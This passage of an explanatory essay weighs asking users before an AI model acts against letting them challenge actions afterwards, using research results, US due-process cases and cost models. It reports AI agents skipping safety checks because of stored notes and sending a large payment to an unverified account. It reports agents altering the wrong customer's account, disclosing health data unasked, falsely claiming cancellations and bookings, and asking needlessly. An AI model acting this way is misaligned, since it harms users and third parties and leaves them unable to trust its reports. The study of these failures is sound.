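The researchers then loaded the notes into new sessions with much higher stakes, where a check would have revealed a problem. Without the notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took the unsafe action less than 1% of the time. With the notes, Sonnet 4.6 took it in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. In one example, an agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. The notes also led agents to skip safety checks that the user had never mentioned and that would not have disturbed anyone.

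More accurate notes would help, but wouldn't be enough. When the researchers supplied the original conversation instead of a note, the two models still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of runs, even though the transcript showed that the user had been talking about a minor chore. The scenarios were simulated and designed to expose this fault, so the rates don't predict how often it happens in ordinary use. Still, the results suggest that an assistant shouldn't be the only judge of what an old permission covers. A builder could store each permission with the action, the records and the period it covers, and have the software block any other use.

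### How consent fails

A vague confirmation prompt doesn't check whether the assistant understood the request. If the assistant responds to the cancellation request with "Are you sure?", the user will say yes because she does want to cancel a flight, and she will learn nothing about the second booking. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian therefore want the consent prompt to name the action and its key details.

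A specific question can still hide an assumption. If a user has bookings for Lisbon and Oslo, "Cancel the Lisbon booking for a $200 voucher?" doesn't reveal that the assistant picked Lisbon because that booking came first. Under the standard that Zhao and colleagues propose, the user's yes doesn't settle which booking to cancel, because the assistant never told her she had a choice. It should mention the Oslo booking even if it is fairly confident she meant Lisbon.

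Sometimes the user can't know the answer to the assistant's question. If it asks her to choose between two reservation numbers, she will guess unless she has the confirmation email in front of her. In the retail test, two thirds of the original tasks gave the simulated customer only a name and postcode, which both accounts shared. When the agent asked for an email address, this customer would invent one, and often picked one that the agent had listed. The two newest models made 14 changes after raising a doubt about the account, and 10 of those followed an answer that couldn't have settled it. An assistant should ask about something the user is likely to know, such as her destination, and check that her answer rules out the other record, because otherwise it still has no consent to act.

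A user who has to approve many actions a day may start approving them without reading, much as a bank employee can sign off on refusals without opening the files. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian caution about people clicking through vague warnings, but they didn't measure how often it happens.

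## Choosing between prior consent and later challenge

A user who clicks through an assistant's questions may approve the wrong action, so she still needs a way to challenge it. But a challenge can come too late to undo the harm. The table compares consent and challenge using the flight cancellation and the refused loan.

| | Prior consent: the assistant asks before cancelling a flight | Later challenge: the borrower appeals a refusal |
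|---|---|---|
| Who holds the power? | The user, until she says yes | The bank, unless a reviewer or court overrules it |
| What must the person know? | Which trip she meant and what cancelling it will cost | That a system refused her, what data it used, and how to object |
| When does harm occur? | After she approves, if at all | Before the challenge begins |
| Who bears the effort? | Every user who has to answer a question | The people whom the decision has already harmed |
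| What happens to third parties? | Nobody asks them. | They can object if they find out and the channel is open to them. |

The user in the flight case usually knows the answer, whereas the borrower has to obtain evidence from the organisation she is complaining about. Asking first can also take users less time overall. Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 cancellation requests and misreads 100 of them. If it asks every user a ten-second question, they spend less than three hours in total. If it acts first and the 100 affected users each spend two hours on an appeal, they spend 200 hours, and some of them still lose their seats.

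The bank can't use consent in the same way, because it doesn't need the borrower's permission to refuse her. But it can show her the facts before it decides and ask, "Our records list an unpaid debt of $4,000. Is this correct?" This amounts to a short hearing in which she can correct the record, though she can't veto the decision.

Prior consent protects third parties least. In Zhao and colleagues' retail test, the original lookup tool led earlier agents to change the wrong customer's account. In 70% to 80% of those cases, the agent had not first questioned whether the account was the right one. The customer talking to the agent couldn't have objected on the other customer's behalf, because nobody had told her that the other customer existed.

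The other customer therefore needs protection that doesn't depend on the user. Besides verifying the user's identity, the shop should send the account holder notice of any change, using the address already on file, and accept complaints from people who never used the assistant.

### Keeping the right to contest after consenting

Article 22(3) of the GDPR lets a borrower contest an automated decision even if she explicitly consented to it, so consent and challenge are complements in EU law. This makes sense because she agrees to let a model decide before she knows the outcome or what is in her file, so her consent does not mean she accepts the decision as right.

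A user who approves one specific cancellation by an assistant has agreed to more than the borrower has. If the assistant described both her bookings and she chose Lisbon by mistake, the mistake is hers, but her approval shouldn't prevent her from complaining if it never mentioned the Oslo booking. Companies will be tempted to treat every approval as a waiver, so the software should keep a copy of what the user saw when she approved.

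### When American courts require a hearing first

Courts faced a similar choice long before AI assistants existed. A government can give someone a hearing before it stops their benefits, or stop the payments first and repay them if it was wrong. Two US Supreme Court cases reached different conclusions about how much of a hearing the government must provide beforehand.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City residents challenged the way the city ended welfare payments. A caseworker who doubted that a recipient still qualified had to discuss it with her, and a supervisor then sent her a letter with reasons. She had seven days to request a review by a higher official, and could send a written statement. If that official agreed with the caseworker, the payments stopped at once. She had to wait until after they stopped to appear before an independent state officer, give evidence in person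 and question witnesses. If she won, she received everything the city had wrongly withheld.

Justice Brennan, writing for the Court, held that this hearing came too late. Someone entitled to welfare might have nothing else to live on while she waited, and having to find food and rent money would make it harder to challenge the decision. The city argued that stopping payments promptly saved money, because most people never contested a termination and those who proved ineligible could rarely repay. The Court accepted that earlier hearings would cost more, but it thought the city could limit the expense by holding them quickly.

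The earlier hearing could be less formal than a trial. The recipient needed notice of the reasons, a chance to speak to the decision-maker and question adverse witnesses, and permission to bring a lawyer. The decision-maker had to be impartial and identify the evidence behind the decision. Letters were not enough, since many recipients couldn't write effectively and couldn't use a letter to respond to the points that turned out to matter to the decision-maker.

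Six years later, the Court declined to extend this rule to disability benefits. A state agency had sent a man named Eldridge a questionnaire, collected reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him that it expected to find him no longer disabled. He disagreed in writing, but his payments stopped. Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, set out three factors for deciding what procedure the Constitution requires:

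- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and how much additional safeguards would help;
- the government's interest, including the money and work that those safeguards would require.

On the private interest, the Court reasoned that the loss was likely to be less severe than in *Goldberg* because disability benefits don't depend on financial need and successful claimants received full back pay. A final decision took more than a year, however. The risk of error seemed lower because these cases depend mainly on medical reports, which doctors can put in writing, and because claimants could see their files and answer the agency's reasons before it stopped paying. As for cost, the Court expected most people to demand a hearing if their payments continued until it was over, which might leave less money for other claimants.

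The parties also disagreed about reversal rates, giving figures that ranged from 58.6% of appealed reconsiderations to 3.3% of all decisions. Powell considered such figures relevant but not decisive. Claimants could submit new evidence at any stage, and officials ordered new medical examinations in about 30% to 40% of appealed cases, so a reversal didn't necessarily mean the first decision had been wrong on the evidence then available.

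Justice Brennan, who wrote the *Goldberg* opinion, dissented. He pointed to indications that, after the payments stopped, the Eldridges lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and the whole family had to sleep in one bed. Back pay would not have returned their home. The majority had deliberately designed its rule for typical cases, and the dissent shows how badly such a rule can misjudge an individual case.

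Eldridge still received notice, reasons and a chance to reply before he lost any benefits. *Mathews* allows the full hearing to come later, but it doesn't support taking a benefit away without warning and offering an appeal only afterward.

Some automated decisions fail even this lower standard. Bellovin's lecture slides, *Contestability*, describe *Barry v. Lyon* (2016), in which Michigan denied Walter Barry and others public assistance because a database wrongly showed that they had outstanding felony warrants. A federal court found that this violated their right to due process. If the state had told them about the supposed warrants and waited for an answer, it might have found the errors before denying them assistance.

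A question beforehand protects people only if silence doesn't count against them, as it could under Michigan's MiDAS system.

### Horvitz's rule for acting, asking or doing nothing

Courts applying *Mathews* weigh the harm of a mistake, the chance of one and the burden of preventing it. In 1999 the computer scientist Eric Horvitz proposed a similar calculation for software that shares work with its user. According to lecture slides by Mutlu, Horvitz tested his principles in LookOut, an email assistant that decided when to help schedule meetings.

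Suppose an email mentions lunch on Tuesday. LookOut could open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wants one, or do nothing. Let $q$ be the probability that the user wants the appointment. The expected value of each option is

$$EU(\text{option}) = q\,U(\text{option, wanted}) + (1-q)\,U(\text{option, unwanted}),$$

where $U$ is how good the result is for the user. The software should choose the option with the highest expected value. Here are some invented values, on a scale from 0 to 1.

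| Option | If she wants the appointment | If she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |

With these values, LookOut should do nothing when $q$ is below 0.40, ask when it is between 0.40 and 0.75, and act when it is above 0.75. If the value of an unwanted action were −7 instead of 0, LookOut should act only when $q$ is above about 0.97. Horvitz also wanted software to take the user's attention into account, because a question is more disruptive when the user is busy.

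Zhao and colleagues propose a stricter standard, which doesn't let an assistant ignore a possible second booking just because one is unlikely. The assistant may therefore ask about trivial things. But it can't estimate the chance of a second booking well if its search tool doesn't show one, and a small chance of error doesn't lessen the harm to a stranger whose flight it cancels. The stricter standard therefore suits permanent actions that could seriously hurt someone, while Horvitz's rule suits ordinary help with the user's own affairs.

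### What acting and asking cost

A simple model compares acting first, and relying on a later challenge, with asking first. Let

- $p$ be the chance that the assistant's reading is wrong;
- $H$ be the harm if it acts on a wrong reading and nobody reverses it;
- $d$ be the chance of a successful challenge in time;
- $u$ be the cost that remains after undoing the action;
- $c$ be the cost of asking;
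- $m$ be the chance that the user approves a wrong reading.

The expected costs are

$$C_{\text{act}} = p\,[(1-d)H + du], \qquad C_{\text{ask}} = c + pmH.$$

Suppose that the assistant misreads one cancellation in ten, so $p = 0.1$. A wrong cancellation costs \$400, half of these mistakes are reversed in time, and reversing one still leaves \$20 of trouble. A question costs \$1 of the user's time, and she approves one wrong reading in ten. Then

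$$C_{\text{act}} = 0.1 \times (0.5 \times 400 + 0.5 \times 20) = 21,$$

$$C_{\text{ask}} = 1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 400 = 5.$$

The assistant should ask before cancelling. If the other values stay the same, asking is the better choice whenever the chance of a wrong reading is above about 0.6%. Acting first becomes better only if users catch and reverse more than about 92% of wrong cancellations, or if they approve more than half of the wrong readings the assistant asks them to confirm.

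Now suppose the assistant is renaming a file. A mistake would do \$5 of harm, the chance of undoing it is 0.9, and the cost left after undoing it is \$0.50, with everything else as before. The expected cost is \$0.095 for acting and \$1.05 for asking, so the assistant should rename the file without asking. Even if it were certain to pick the wrong name, the expected cost of acting would be \$0.95, which is less than the cost of the question alone.

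The formula for asking assumes that the user can't challenge an action she has approved. If she keeps that right, with the same chance of success, the cost of asking becomes

$$c + pm\,[(1-d)H + du] = 1 + 0.01 \times 210 = 3.10$$

for the flight. Asking first and allowing a challenge afterwards is therefore cheaper than relying on either alone, which is a practical argument for the GDPR's approach.

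The bank can use the model to decide whether to show applicants their records before refusing them. Suppose that 5% of refusals rest on a wrong record and that each of these costs the applicant \$250. One in ten wrongly refused applicants appeals successfully in time, which reduces the cost to \$50. Refusing first then costs an average of \$11.50 per refusal. If showing applicants their records first costs \$2 per message in money and time, and misses 30% of the errors, the average cost is \$5.75.

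But the bank pays for much of the message, while the applicant bears most of the cost of an error. A bank that counts only its own expenses therefore has little reason to ask first, even when asking would lower the total cost to both.

### What the model leaves out

The model adds up everyone's costs as if one person bore them all. Sparing a thousand users a question that costs each of them \$1 doesn't compensate the other Sophia Silva for losing a \$400 flight. She may also discover the cancellation only at the airport, so she is much less likely than the user to challenge it in time.

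The model also leaves out a person's claim to be told what others do with her affairs, even if she suffers no loss. In Liu's test, agents making ordinary bookings sent the user's health condition to the service provider in 45 of 2,567 runs, although nobody had asked for it. Many of these disclosures might never have harmed the user, so they would count for little in the model, but she would still have good reason to object. The model also omits the value that Crummey sees in a fair hearing, even for someone who loses.

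$c$ and $m$ are fixed in the model, but frequent questions may make users careless. If the share of wrong readings that users approve rises from 10% to 60%, asking about the flight costs \$25, which is more than acting first costs. Liu built a rule-based program that always asked before acting. It completed every booking correctly but asked an average of 2.12 unnecessary questions per booking. The simulated user never tired and always answered correctly, so the test doesn't measure how often real people would approve something without reading it.

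Careful assistants don't have to ask constantly. Another of Liu's programs also completed every booking correctly, without asking any unnecessary questions. Among the 17 language models, the more successful tended to ask fewer unnecessary questions, partly because the smallest models kept repeating themselves. Some agents in Zhao and colleagues' tests asked far too much. Mistral Large 3, for example, acted on only 8% of requests that had exactly one matching record.

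Waiting for an answer can also do harm. If a bank sees someone using a stolen card, it should freeze the card at once and contact the customer afterwards, because the freeze is easy to lift and the stolen money may be hard to recover.

Finally, the model covers one mistake at a time. Users who correct an assistant in conversation usually don't complain, so nobody may notice that a faulty search tool is causing hundreds of the same corrections. The builder should log corrections and look for patterns, as a bank should with successful appeals.

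### Acting first and telling the user

Disclosure with undo could combine the advantages of both methods, since it doesn't interrupt the user but still lets her reverse a mistake. Suppose the airline holds cancelled seats for a day, and the assistant reports cancellations promptly enough that users reverse 95% of the wrong ones. Acting first would then cost \$3.90, compared with \$5 for asking.

In practice, assistants often don't tell the user when another record also matched. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier agents tasks in which the search displayed one record but counted two matches. This time the agents were told through the action tool that the action could be undone, and they had a tool for restoring the record. Agents that had held back when the action was permanent now acted more often. Of the 12 that acted, 11 told the user about another match in at most half of the runs in which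 they acted. Even a word such as "another" or "both" in the final message counted as telling the user, so the test was generous.

If an assistant tells the user about only half of its cancellations, and she wouldn't otherwise notice them, she catches about 48% of the wrong ones instead of 95%. The cost of acting first rises to about \$22, which eliminates the advantage of disclosure.

The timing of a disclosure matters as much as its content. In the version with a permanent action, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other record in 63% of the runs in which it acted, but only after the action could no longer be stopped or undone.

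The newest models weren't tested on the reversible version. They never acted on a counted second match when the action was permanent, but they may be less cautious when they know they can undo it.

A user also can't object in time if the assistant's report is false. Liu tested whether 17 open-weight models could cancel subscriptions on a simulated website that tried to keep the customer with guilt-inducing wording, offers of a discount or a pause, and an exit survey. Nine models cancelled every time. But 440 of the roughly 2,700 runs ended without a cancellation, and in 184 of those the model told the user that it had cancelled.

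One model with 0.8 billion parameters produced 108 of the false reports, so the overall rate is a poor measure of the best assistants. Still, seven models made at least five false reports each. A user who believes such a report has no reason to check and keeps paying for the subscription. In the separate booking test, agents reported making 795 bookings that they had never confirmed, though one model accounted for 678 of these.

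Telling agents in advance to refuse retention offers prevented one of the problems. No agent given that instruction accepted a discount or a pause. Without it, agents accepted such an offer in 168 of 1,343 runs, even though the user had asked them to cancel.

A builder should use separate software, rather than the assistant, to tell the user what was done. After each action, this software should check the airline's record and send the user the result, the deadline for undoing the action and a button to undo it. If the search matched two bookings, the software can add this to the message. It should also send a similar notice to the passenger named on the booking, whose contact details may differ from the user's.

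Some actions can't be undone. An assistant that can restore a deleted file still can't recall an email it has sent, or make a stranger forget a customer's address it has revealed. Such actions need a check beforehand, even if the software labels them reversible.

### Which procedure to use

For most actions, a builder can choose a procedure by asking whether the effect can be reversed, how much is at stake, how much doubt remains and who is affected. If more than one row fits an action, it is safest to apply the safeguards from all of them.

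| Example | Can it be undone? | Stakes | Doubt about the reading or facts | Who is affected? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming a file | Easily | Low | Any | Only the user | Act, and leave a visible record with an undo button. |
| Booking a refundable hotel room | For a few days | Moderate | Some | Only the user | Act if separate software will tell her in time. Otherwise ask. |
| Cancelling one of the user's two flights | No | High | Which flight she means | Only the user | Search first. If doubt remains, describe both flights and ask. |
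| Cancelling the user's only flight for a voucher | No | High | None about which flight | Only the user | Ask her to approve the exact loss, unless she already has. |
| Changing a booking in another person's name | Perhaps | Moderate or high | Any | Someone who gave no instruction | Confirm the user's authority before acting. Notify the other person and let that person object. |
| Freezing a card during suspected fraud | Easily | High, and rising with delay | Some | The customer and perhaps a shop | Freeze it, tell the customer at once and review the case quickly. |
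| Refusing a loan | Partly | High | The file may be wrong | The applicant | Show her the record and wait for corrections before deciding. Keep an appeal. |
| Stopping a benefit that someone lives on | Money yes, hardship no | Very high | Any | The recipient and her family | Give notice, reasons and a hearing before stopping it. Keep an appeal. |
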